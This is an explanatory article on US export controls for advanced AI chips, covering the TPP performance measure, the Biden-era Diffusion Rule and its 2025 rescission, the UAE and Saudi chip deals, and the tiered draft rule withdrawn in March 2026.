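# The withdrawal of the US draft rule on worldwide AI chip exports, March 2026

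## US chip export licensing and the Diffusion Rule

On 13 March 2026 the US Commerce Department withdrew a draft regulation that would have required US approval for exports of artificial intelligence (AI) chips to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The draft was meant to replace the Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation of January 2025 that the Trump administration had rejected in May 2025. The administration had still not issued a replacement when it withdrew the draft, Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported that day, so foreign buyers and US chip makers still did not know the terms on which the most powerful chips could be exported.

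### Export licences and the first chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out which goods, software and technology need an export licence, which is permission from BIS to ship a controlled item to a given buyer or country. The EAR also set a review policy for each kind of export. BIS reviews some applications under a presumption of approval, granting the licence unless it finds a reason to refuse, and others under a presumption of denial, refusing unless the applicant can show a reason to grant it. For most buyers, a presumption of denial amounts to a ban. Licence exceptions allow an exporter to ship without applying for a licence if the shipment meets the listed conditions.

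The EAR apply well beyond US territory. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, but BIS claims jurisdiction over a foreign-made chip if certain US technology or software was used to make it or the plant that produced it. A shipment of Nvidia processors from Taiwan to Malaysia can therefore need a US licence.

BIS gets these powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and collect comments before making a rule. It often issues interim final rules, which can take effect on publication, and collects comments afterwards. The main chip controls of 2022, 2023 and 2025 were all interim final rules.

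In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, out of concern that the Chinese military and security services would use them for weapons design, military decision-making and mass surveillance. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS extended the requirement to more countries, citing reports that countries of concern were obtaining restricted chips through third countries. The law firm Mayer Brown counted 40 additional countries in *BIS Expands October 2022 Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing*. Licence applications faced a presumption of denial if the destination was Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the Export Administration Regulations), which includes China. The same presumption applied to any company with its headquarters or ultimate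 parent in one of these places, wherever the company operated. Applications for the other listed countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, had a presumption of approval, so the licence requirement mainly let BIS see where the chips were going. A buyer in Poland or Brazil with no such parent company needed no licence.

### Total processing performance

To decide which chips count as advanced, the 2023 rule uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The basic operation in AI computing is the multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula is

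TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions, and the bit length is that of the larger input to the multiplication. The factor of 2 is there because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally just the speed printed on the data sheet. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. If it has several processing units, the exporter adds them up.

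Nvidia's H100, the best-known AI chip of 2023 and 2024, is a convenient unit of comparison. Nvidia rates its main data-centre version at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. (The data sheet's headline figure is twice that, but it assumes "sparse" data, with many zeros that the chip can skip, and BIS disregards such gains.) Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of 15,832. The TPP is the same at 16 bits, because the chip runs at half the speed on numbers twice as long.

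The main threshold for control is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. A smaller chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls under the strictest category if its performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. Without that second test, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from more small chips.

### What the Diffusion Rule required

The Biden administration published the Diffusion Rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office. Earlier controls had aimed to keep even small numbers of chips out of particular countries, while this rule covered large numbers of chips going everywhere else.

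In support of the Diffusion Rule, BIS argued that training the most capable AI models takes thousands of advanced chips working together for months, so whoever controls where large clusters of chips are built has considerable control over who can train such models. It also argued that chips sold to friendly countries could still be diverted, citing reports of Chinese companies buying through subsidiaries in places where no licence was necessary. But BIS accepted that foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would miss, and that US developers might need to build clusters abroad. A worldwide ban would have prevented both, so BIS chose a worldwide licence requirement, with exceptions and quotas that depended on the country, the quantity and the buyer's security. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, adds a further aim, to keep most AI data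 centres in the United States and allied countries.

Eighteen close partners faced the lightest restrictions: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company located in one of these countries, with its headquarters and ultimate parent there or in the United States, could buy unlimited chips under a licence exception. It had to certify that it would not pass the chips on to outsiders without permission, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model above the rule's size threshold. Once a buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, the certificate had to go to BIS as well.

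For Country Group D:5 and Macau nothing changed, and the presumption of denial stayed in place.

The rule mainly affected a middle group made up of the rest of the world, including India, Israel, Switzerland, the Gulf states and 17 of the 27 members of the European Union. The requirements for a buyer in these countries depended on how much computing power it wanted.

The rule included a licence exception for small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year. The White House put this at roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). That is about 15,800 TPP per chip, the rating of an H100. A university in Warsaw could have bought 500 H100s without a licence, but only directly from an exporter, because the exception did not cover sales through distributors.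 The university would also have had to certify that the order kept it within the annual limit. The exporter would then have sent BIS the certificate, along with a notice for any shipment above 3.2 million TPP (some 200 chips).

Larger orders needed a licence, and BIS counted the chips it licensed against a national quota. Each country in the middle group had a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. Applications within the quota had a presumption of approval, and BIS would refuse any beyond it. A government could get its country's quota raised to up to double, or about 100,000 H100s, by giving the US government assurances about the security of the chips. The 2026 draft also included government-to-government assurances, but in a different role.

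Very large data centres would have exhausted a national quota at once, so the rule offered them two kinds of advance approval. Both built on a scheme that BIS opened to data centres in October 2024. Under that scheme, an operator passes one security review and then receives chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

The "universal" authorisation was for operators with headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 partners, in practice mainly the big American cloud companies. It allowed them to build anywhere outside Country Group D:5 and Macau. An operator could place no more than 25 per cent of its total computing power in the middle group, outside the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country in that group. A US company also had to keep at least half of its total at home. A US company with the equivalent of a million H100s could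 therefore place up to 250,000 of them in the middle group and could, in principle, install up to 70,000 in India, more than the whole Indian quota allowed.

Operators from the middle group could also apply for the "national" authorisation, country by country. Its limit applied to each company in each country, rose over time, and did not count against the national quota. The table gives the permitted totals, converted at 15,832 TPP per chip.

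| Period | Cumulative limit per company and country (million TPP) | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
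| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The TPP limits equal round numbers of H100s, so it seems fairly clear that BIS chose the number of chips first and then converted it to TPP. BIS described the limits as about twelve months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. They were meant to let an approved operator in the middle group follow the frontier without reaching it. This depended on a forecast of cluster sizes three years ahead, and BIS itself expected the largest clusters to grow many times over by the end of the decade. It set no figures for the years after 2027.

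### The control on model weights

The Diffusion Rule also covered the weights of AI models, which no earlier US export control had done. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output. Anyone who steals them has the model and can copy it without limit, which is not possible with a stolen chip.

The control on model weights applied to models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. 10,000 H100s running continuously at their 16-bit peak would take almost four months to perform that many, and real clusters would take longer because they run well below their peak. BIS considered the amount of computation a reasonable proxy for a model's capabilities, but acknowledged that better measures might emerge. Exporting such weights required a licence for every destination, with a presumption of denial outside the partner countries. A licence exception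 let companies from the United States and the partner countries store weights abroad if they met specified security standards, but never in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The control also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to the EAR.

Published ("open-weight") models were exempt, and so was any closed model less capable than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a model when a better one was free to download. As open models improved, the exemption would extend to more capable closed models. The rule also placed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet, so a customer in Jakarta could keep using a model hosted in Virginia as long as the weights stayed there.

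### Objections from industry and allied governments

Morrison Foerster reported that chip and AI executives told the outgoing administration the rule would stymie development, and that European Union officials feared for their access to chips. The officials had reason to worry, because the list of partners included Germany and France but not Poland or Portugal. The rule therefore divided the EU's single market between countries with unlimited supply and countries with a national quota.

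Nvidia had fought the quotas while they were still under discussion. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates lobbied hard for looser terms in the spring of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers*. But Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned against export rules that were too lenient, arguing that the United States needed to protect its technology.

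In April 2025 seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule. According to Jenner & Block's summary of their letter, the senators complained of burdens on US companies and argued that countries unable to get enough American chips would turn to "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes or build their own technology.

A quota on American chips limits a country's computing power only if the country cannot buy chips elsewhere. It is hard to say how good the alternatives were in early 2025. In *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework*, the law firm Kirkland noted press reports that the Chinese company Huawei was delivering clusters of its Ascend chips, which Huawei claimed outperformed comparable Nvidia products on important measures. A manufacturer's claims about its own product are weak evidence. They also do not show how many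 chips Huawei could spare for export, and the number would have to be large for the senators' argument to hold. Still, the American quotas ran to the end of 2027, and a supplier that could not fill the gap in 2025 might have been able to by then.

The complaint about complexity is less speculative. The rule filled 41 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. An exporter had to know the buyer's location, its ultimate parent company, its purchases from every other supplier that year and, if a licence was needed, how much of the national quota was left.

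### The announcement of 13 May 2025

The Diffusion Rule formally took effect on 13 January 2025, but BIS gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of it, which left the new administration to decide whether to keep it. In the week before President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May, a BIS spokesperson called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised "a much simpler rule" in its place, Axios reported. Nvidia's shares closed more than 3 per cent up on the news that the administration would scrap the rule.

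The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) officially announced the rescission on 13 May, two days before the compliance date, in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). According to the press release, the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS planned to publish a regulation formalising the rescission and would issue a replacement "in the future", without giving a date for either. It gave no terms for the replacement beyond Kessler's wish to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries.

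On the same day BIS issued three pieces of guidance that pointed towards stricter enforcement against China. One warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export rules, because their makers had probably needed US licences and not obtained them. This made Huawei's chips riskier to buy just as the quotas on American chips were dropped. Another warned of the consequences of letting Chinese companies train AI models on US chips, and the last listed warning signs of smuggling.

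The announcement did not remove the Diffusion Rule from the EAR, because a press release cannot amend a regulation. BIS had written the rule's provisions into the EAR in January, and removing them required another rule in the Federal Register. The government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda listed one, titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", according to the Federal Register's entry for the original rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). No such rule had appeared when the Commerce Department withdrew its draft in March 2026, Freifeld reported. Exporters therefore faced a rule that BIS had said it would not enforce, while the 2022 and 2023 controls still applied. A copy of the EAR on the CustomsMobile website, last checked for updates on 26 August 2026, still required applicants for AI chip licences to attach a purchase order and add up the TPP of their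 shipments, both requirements that the Diffusion Rule had introduced.

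## Attempts to replace the Diffusion Rule from May 2025 to February 2026

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, but had not yet decided on a replacement. In June, Tim Mooney, acting head of the division that drafts BIS regulations, told an industry advisory committee that the formal rescission was in a second round of clearance with other departments and would "hopefully" appear "fairly soon". The security concerns behind the Diffusion Rule would not go away, but officials were still discussing how far a new rule should go, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still 'Discussing' Replacement for AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times* (2025). The rescission took longer than Mooney hoped, and had still not been issued when the law firm Miller & Chevalier reviewed export controls in mid-2026.

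Exporters at the June meeting complained that BIS was not processing their licences. Mooney answered that BIS was still processing them, though some took longer than usual. Later in the meeting Katherine Moy, a trade lawyer at Microsoft, said that licensing had "basically ground to a halt" over the previous six months. Any replacement rule that required more licences would add to the queue.

### The plan for Malaysia and Thailand

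The next proposal was much narrower than the Diffusion Rule. According to Bloomberg's *US Plans AI Chip Curbs on Malaysia, Thailand Over China Concerns* (2025), the Commerce Department had drafted a rule restricting AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining Nvidia processors through intermediaries there. Neither country was on BIS's 2023 list, so most buyers there needed no licence while the Diffusion Rule was unenforced.

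Free Malaysia Today, which carried the Bloomberg report, gave more of the terms in *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand* (2025). Officials planned to publish the new controls together with the formal rescission of the Diffusion Rule, and to keep the existing controls on China and the 2023 list. Companies headquartered in the United States or a few dozen friendly countries could have kept shipping to Malaysia and Thailand without a licence for the first few months. Further exemptions would have protected supply chains, because many chip companies rely on plants in Southeast Asia for packaging, the step in which a finished chip gets its protective casing.

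The public evidence of smuggling was suggestive at best. Trade data showed a surge in chip shipments to Malaysia, but Oracle and other companies were building large data centres there, which would have produced a surge anyway. Prosecutors in Singapore had charged three men with fraud over the final destination of servers that were shipped from there to Malaysia and may have contained advanced Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was "no evidence" of diversion, but he was not referring to any particular country, and Nvidia stood to lose sales if exports were restricted.

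Ten days after the report, Malaysia began requiring anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from the country to obtain a permit and notify the government at least 30 days ahead, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). This could help prevent the re-export of chips if exporters declared them. It did not address remote access, in which a Chinese company uses chips in a Malaysian data centre over a network.

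BIS did not publish the Malaysia and Thailand rule in 2025. By February 2026 it had moved to a draft that applied to almost every country, though it returned to Malaysia and Thailand later that year. Smugglers could have evaded a two-country rule by moving their business to a third country, but it is unclear whether BIS changed its approach for this reason. Reports of the July plan came from anonymous sources, who warned that the text could still change, and the Commerce Department did not comment on it.

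Even if BIS had published the rule, it would have been "far from a comprehensive replacement", according to the same sources. It did not set security conditions for American chips in foreign data centres, the issue that mattered most to the Gulf states. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had outlined such conditions to Congress in June, saying that allies could buy AI chips if an approved American operator ran the data centre and the cloud service connected to it. Taken literally, this was stricter for small buyers than the Diffusion Rule. A university in Warsaw, for example, could have bought 500 H100s and run them itself under the Diffusion Rule, but would have needed an American operator under Lutnick's conditions.

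### The AI Action Plan and the report of no replacement

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July, emphasised exports. It called for selling the "full AI technology stack" (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join an American AI alliance, on the grounds that countries unable to buy from the United States would turn to its rivals. The Commerce Department would collect proposals for export packages from groups of companies. Other agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, would then help arrange deals that met American security requirements.

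An accompanying executive order gave the department 90 days to set up the programme. Each proposal had to name its target countries and comply with existing export controls, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The packages were meant to promote exports, but a company selected for the programme would still need any licence the EAR required.

The plan was more specific about enforcement. It recommended exploring location verification features, which show where a chip is, to ensure that advanced chips were not in countries of concern. It also proposed that the Commerce Department work with intelligence agencies to track diversion, and carry out more checks on how buyers used their chips in high-risk countries, especially those where BIS had no export control officer. Allies were to adopt American controls and not "backfill" by selling China what American companies could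 not. If they refused, the United States could use tariffs or its claim to jurisdiction over foreign-made products that depend on American technology.

The plan's chapter on exports contains no replacement for the Diffusion Rule, no list of countries and no limits on quantity. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted that the plan also did not define the "AI alliance", and expected the security requirements to resemble those of the Gulf agreements. The February 2026 draft was titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" after the plan, which had left the main licensing questions open.

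Six days after the plan appeared, Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) reported that the administration was debating whether to drop the replacement. Two industry sources said that White House and Commerce Department officials disagreed and had not made a final decision. White House spokesman Kush Desai neither confirmed nor denied the report, responding with a general statement about leading in AI while keeping advanced technology from adversaries.

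The evidence for the story is thin, since it relies on two anonymous people from an industry that had fought the Diffusion Rule, and they may have been describing what they hoped for. But the story fits other events of that month. The administration had just assured Nvidia that it could resume sales to China of the H20, a less powerful chip, and Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security thought that "the tech side has the upper hand". Semafor's reporters suggested a further motive, that having no new rule would give Trump more room in trade talks with China.

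### The regulatory agenda of September 2025

The administration officially revived its plan for a replacement in September, when it published its first regulatory agenda, a twice-yearly schedule of planned rules, under the label "spring 2025". The agenda listed the rescission of the Diffusion Rule and a new proposal, the "Framework for Secure Sharing of Advanced AI Technology with Trusted U.S. Partners Worldwide", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls*. BIS said the framework would secure advanced chips while promoting AI innovation among the United States and its partners.

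The law firm Baker Botts noted in *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework* that the proposal's target date of August 2025 had already passed. The firm expected the trusted partners to include Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United Kingdom, all of which had been among the 18 close partners under the Diffusion Rule.

The promise of a "more streamlined framework" came in the agenda's entry for the rescission. According to the abstract quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), BIS intended to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule's changes to the EAR and to issue a new rule for the secure deployment of American AI technology abroad. BIS had announced in May that it was rescinding the whole rule, but the word "portions" left it free to keep some parts.

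This entry became the February 2026 draft. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had filed it under the Diffusion Rule's own identification number, 0694-AJ90, and later changed the title. BIS had listed the other entry, the trusted-partner framework, as a proposed rule, on which companies and foreign governments could have commented before it took effect. It sent the February draft for review as a final rule, so the rule could become law before the public saw the text. The agenda is solid evidence that BIS still planned a replacement in the autumn of 2025, but it contains little about the terms, and its dates proved useless.

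### The Gulf agreements

Meanwhile the administration was negotiating chip exports one country at a time. On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS announced the rescission, Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 would build the campus, beginning with a 1-gigawatt data centre, and American companies would operate the data centres. The framework for the project was a new agreement between the two governments, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), the governments would set up a working group within 30 days to carry out the agreement.

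Washington wanted to prevent the diversion of chips and to control remote access to them. The UAE undertook to prevent diversion and to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones. To control remote access, the two governments would tighten know-your-customer checks, in which a cloud company establishes who its customers are, and would reserve the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. These terms could keep Chinese AI firms from using the campus's computing power, but the official announcements do not explicitly ban serving them, so the strength of the limit would depend on the checks and on whom the governments approved.

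The UAE also had to promise to build or finance data centres in the United States "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). An October Bloomberg report, published by NDTV as *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), said instead that the UAE would match the value of its chip shipments with investment in the United States. A data centre costs more than the chips inside it, so matching the capacity would cost more. Both conditions were part of an Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years, which the UAE had not broken down into projects.

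The official statements did not include the number of chips. Sources told Reuters that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips a year (*UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*). According to NDTV, a fifth of them were for G42, and the United States had earlier planned to approve up to about 100,000 chips a year for the whole country. Some officials thought that the United States had received too little in return for the increase, particularly on China, and that the May agreement lacked detailed security conditions.

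The UAE's national quota under the Diffusion Rule was at most 100,000 H100s over three years, but it did not cover the large American cloud companies, so it is a poor comparison for the total. The comparison is closer for G42, which at 100,000 chips a year would have had about 300,000 by the end of 2027. The Diffusion Rule would have let an approved company like G42 reach a similar number, 320,000 H100s, although the newer chips were much more powerful than H100s.

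### From announcement to licences

After the May announcements, exporters still needed licences to ship chips to the Gulf. Microsoft obtained one in September and described itself as the first company to receive a licence for the UAE under the Trump administration. The licence allowed it to ship GB300s, an advanced Nvidia product, with the combined computing power of 60,400 older A100 chips, or roughly 19,000 H100s by the TPP measure. Microsoft already had a detailed security agreement with G42 that covered cybersecurity, physical security and customer checks. The two companies made it alongside Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, in consultation with the US and UAE governments.

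By early October BIS had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies in the UAE, including Oracle, but none for G42. A US official told Bloomberg that the licences followed concrete Emirati plans for an equal amount of investment. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report* cited a Wall Street Journal report that Lutnick had been holding back approval until the UAE finalised its investments, though accounts of who was to blame conflicted. Concern about the UAE's ties to China also delayed approval. Robert Mogielnicki warned in AGSI's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment* that bureaucratic resistance in Washington could hold up licences further, and that extra investment conditions would make the Gulf's plans more expensive.

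Saudi Arabia took a similar route. Tareq Amin, chief executive of its state-owned AI company, Humain, said in Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025) that the company had given American officials detailed guarantees, including a promise to buy no Huawei equipment. In November Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington, where the two countries signed an AI memorandum and the Saudi government raised its investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025). The pledge covered the whole economy, and the official texts show no sign of a matching condition like the Emirati one. The two governments' *Joint Statement* (2025) on AI mentions the supply of advanced semiconductors but gives no security terms.

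On 19 November, six months after the Abu Dhabi announcement, the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and Humain themselves. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. For G42, that was about a third of the reported annual allocation. The approvals seemed to relax Lutnick's June condition, since the buyers were now local companies, but the department did not say who would operate the chips.

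It also did not publish the security requirements, which it was still discussing with both companies. Mackenzie Hawkins reported in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that the wider agreements contained terms against diversion, but sources would not describe the conditions attached to the two approvals. In March 2026, Alper and Nellis of Reuters reported, from a document they had seen, that the administration had already required government-to-government assurances from Saudi Arabia before it could buy advanced chips, in addition to Humain's own guarantees. The draft rule would have extended this requirement to other countries, but the content of the Saudi assurances remained undisclosed.

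### A general rule or separate deals

Negotiating the Gulf agreements let the administration adjust the terms to each buyer and obtain investment pledges and promises about Huawei that would have been hard to write into a rule for every country. But approving two local companies took six months of talks, even though their governments were rich and eager to buy. BIS could hardly repeat that for every country that wanted a data centre.

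The agreements were harder to copy because their conditions were secret, so a government in East Africa or South Asia could not prepare to meet them. In the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), Mohammed Soliman of the institute, a Washington research organisation, called the approvals a "blueprint" for other countries, but asked the Commerce Department to publish its requirements and set a timetable for deliveries. Soliman also noted that one gigawatt of computing power takes around 500,000 chips, so the 35,000 approved in November would supply about 7 per cent of a gigawatt.

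The administration's bargaining power in the Gulf came from the 2023 licence requirement. Saudi Arabia and the UAE could not get advanced chips without Washington's approval, so Washington could ask for something in return. It had no such leverage over buyers in Poland or Malaysia while BIS left the Diffusion Rule unenforced. To get similar terms from those countries, it would first have to require a licence there. A worldwide rule could therefore replace separate deals, if it set fixed conditions that any buyer could meet, or be used to force more deals.

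In January 2026 BIS revised its licensing policy for exports of certain chips to China, but it had still not published a general rule. On 26 February OIRA, the White House office that reviews draft regulations, announced that it had received a draft of one.

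## What the draft would have required of chip buyers

BIS never published the draft it sent to OIRA on 26 February 2026, so outsiders know its terms only from press reports of early March. BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls* pointed out that the text did not reach the Federal Register. Alper and Nellis of Reuters had seen a document setting out the proposal, while Bloomberg and Axios relied on sources.

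The draft ran to 129 pages and was the sixth version BIS had written, according to a source cited in Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026). The press described only a small part of it, mainly the size thresholds and the conditions attached to them. Press accounts differ slightly, possibly because reporters heard about different versions. Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that the rule could "change substantially or be shelved entirely".

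The reports agree on the basic design. Companies would have needed US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, wherever the buyer was, with stricter conditions for larger numbers of chips. The Biden administration had started from the premise that close allies should be exempt from most restrictions, which Alper and Nellis considered the main difference between the two approaches.

### Fewer than 1,000 chips

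Bloomberg's sources expected a fairly simple review for orders of fewer than 1,000 chips. The document that Reuters saw also offered a way to avoid the licence altogether. The exporter, such as Nvidia or AMD, would have to monitor the chips after the sale, and the buyer would have to agree to use software that stopped the chips from being linked to others in a cluster.

The second condition makes sense because companies train large AI models by dividing the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A smuggler who collected fifty small orders in one building would have enough chips for a large cluster, but could not make them work together while the software was running. The Diffusion Rule had addressed the same risk with an annual limit for each buyer and a certificate that the buyer had kept to it. A false certificate could defeat that system, whereas under the draft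 the smuggler would have had to disable the software without the exporter noticing.

It is unclear which links the software would have blocked. Nvidia sells its GB300 in racks of 72 connected chips, so cutting every connection would have made the product nearly useless. The software would more probably have let the chips in one installation work together but stopped them from connecting to chips elsewhere. Reuters' description is consistent with this reading but does not confirm it.

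The monitoring condition is just as vague. It could have meant checking where the chips were, like the location verification the AI Action Plan recommended exploring, or checking what the buyer did with them. A hospital might accept location checks but refuse to let an exporter monitor how it used the chips. Reuters did not report how long the exporter would have to monitor the chips or what it would have to do if one disappeared.

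### From 1,000 to 200,000 chips

Companies building larger clusters would have needed clearance from the US government before applying for a licence, according to Bloomberg. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* noted that this applied to the Diffusion Rule's 18 close partners too. Bloomberg's sources said a buyer might also have had to disclose its business model and allow US officials to visit the site.

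The business model matters because an export licence covers the delivery of chips, while a data centre's customers can be anywhere. A car maker that buys 5,000 chips to develop its own driving software presents little risk of remote access by Chinese companies, but a cloud company that buys as many to rent out presents more, and how much more depends on which customers it accepts. Disclosure of the business model would have let BIS distinguish the two before granting a licence, though the press accounts do not explain what BIS would have done with the information.

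Reuters' document set a heavier condition for foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips. They would have had to provide government-to-government assurances, the kind of security promise that Washington had already obtained from Saudi Arabia. Because a company cannot give such an assurance itself, it would have had to wait for its government to reach an understanding with the United States, and a dispute between the two governments could have delayed its order.

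Under the Diffusion Rule, such assurances were optional, and a government in the middle group could give them to raise its quota. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes arrangements that would have covered clean energy as well as export controls and technology security. The draft made assurances a condition of buying, even for the 18 close partners.

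The burden would have depended on whether one agreement between Berlin and Washington could cover every German buyer, which the reports don't make clear. If it could, the condition would have delayed the first few orders and then mattered little. If each order needed its own assurance, German officials would have had to take part in every sizeable purchase in the country.

"Up to 100,000" also doesn't specify a lower limit. Reuters described separate terms for installations of fewer than 1,000 chips, so the requirement for assurances presumably began at 1,000, though the draft may have had another step in between. Bloomberg reported that the host government would be involved only at 200,000 chips. By that account, a company buying 60,000 could have dealt with BIS alone, whereas by Reuters' account its government would have had to make promises to Washington.

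The two accounts also differ on which buyers could face site visits. Alper and Nellis reported that installations of up to 200,000 chips "could also require visits" from export control officials, which suggests that only buyers of more than 100,000 chips could face them. Bloomberg reported that visits were possible for any cluster too large for the simple review. Both reports describe the visits as something BIS could demand, so a buyer might not have been able to tell even from the full text whether to expect one.

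### 200,000 chips or more

For the largest orders, the administration was considering a requirement that foreign countries invest in American AI data centres "or security guarantees", as Reuters put it. No earlier US chip control had contained such a condition. Bloomberg's sources said the host government would have to become involved, and would have to both make security commitments and invest in the United States.

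The "or" in Reuters' wording matters to a government with little money to invest abroad, because it could have offered a security guarantee alone. But Reuters also reported that firms buying far fewer chips already had to provide government assurances. If a security guarantee was enough at 200,000 chips, the top tier would have added little, unless the guarantee was much stricter than those assurances. The tiers are more coherent in Bloomberg's version. Officials may also not have decided, since Reuters wrote only that they were "considering" the condition. Freifeld repeated the "or" when the Commerce Department withdrew the draft, but relied on the same document, so the second report adds little support to the first.

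Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg reported a fixed ratio between chips and investment, which would have determined how much a buyer's country had to invest. At Mohammed Soliman's estimate of around 500,000 chips per gigawatt, 200,000 chips would fill a data centre of about 0.4 gigawatts. If the United States had asked for equal capacity, as the White House said the UAE had promised, the buyer's country would have had to build or finance another 0.4 gigawatts in the United States. If it had asked for a quarter of that capacity, 0.1 gigawatts would have been enough. Leaving the ratio out of the rule would have let the administration negotiate it case by case.

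The Commerce Department acknowledged the connection with the Gulf agreements in a statement on X on 5 March, which said that officials were discussing "formalizing that approach". The draft would not have copied the approach exactly. The UAE had to come up with investment plans before BIS approved chips for American companies there, and the approval for G42 in November 2025 covered only 35,000 GB300s, far below the level at which the draft would have made investment a condition. Either the draft was more lenient than the practice it was meant to formalise, or the administration intended to keep asking for investment in smaller deals without a rule that required it.

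Tom's Hardware pointed out that the Diffusion Rule, unlike the draft, never made investment in American AI infrastructure a condition of buying chips.

### How the draft counted chips

The trade press gave the draft's thresholds in GB300s, while CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* gives the Diffusion Rule's limits in H100s, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

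Nvidia rates the AI chip in the GB300 at 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, not counting the gains from sparse data. Multiplying by the bit length gives a TPP of 60,000, nearly four times that of an H100. The draft's three main thresholds then come out as follows:

| Reported threshold (GB300s) | Million TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 3,800 |
| 100,000 | 6,000 | 380,000 |
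| 200,000 | 12,000 | 760,000 |

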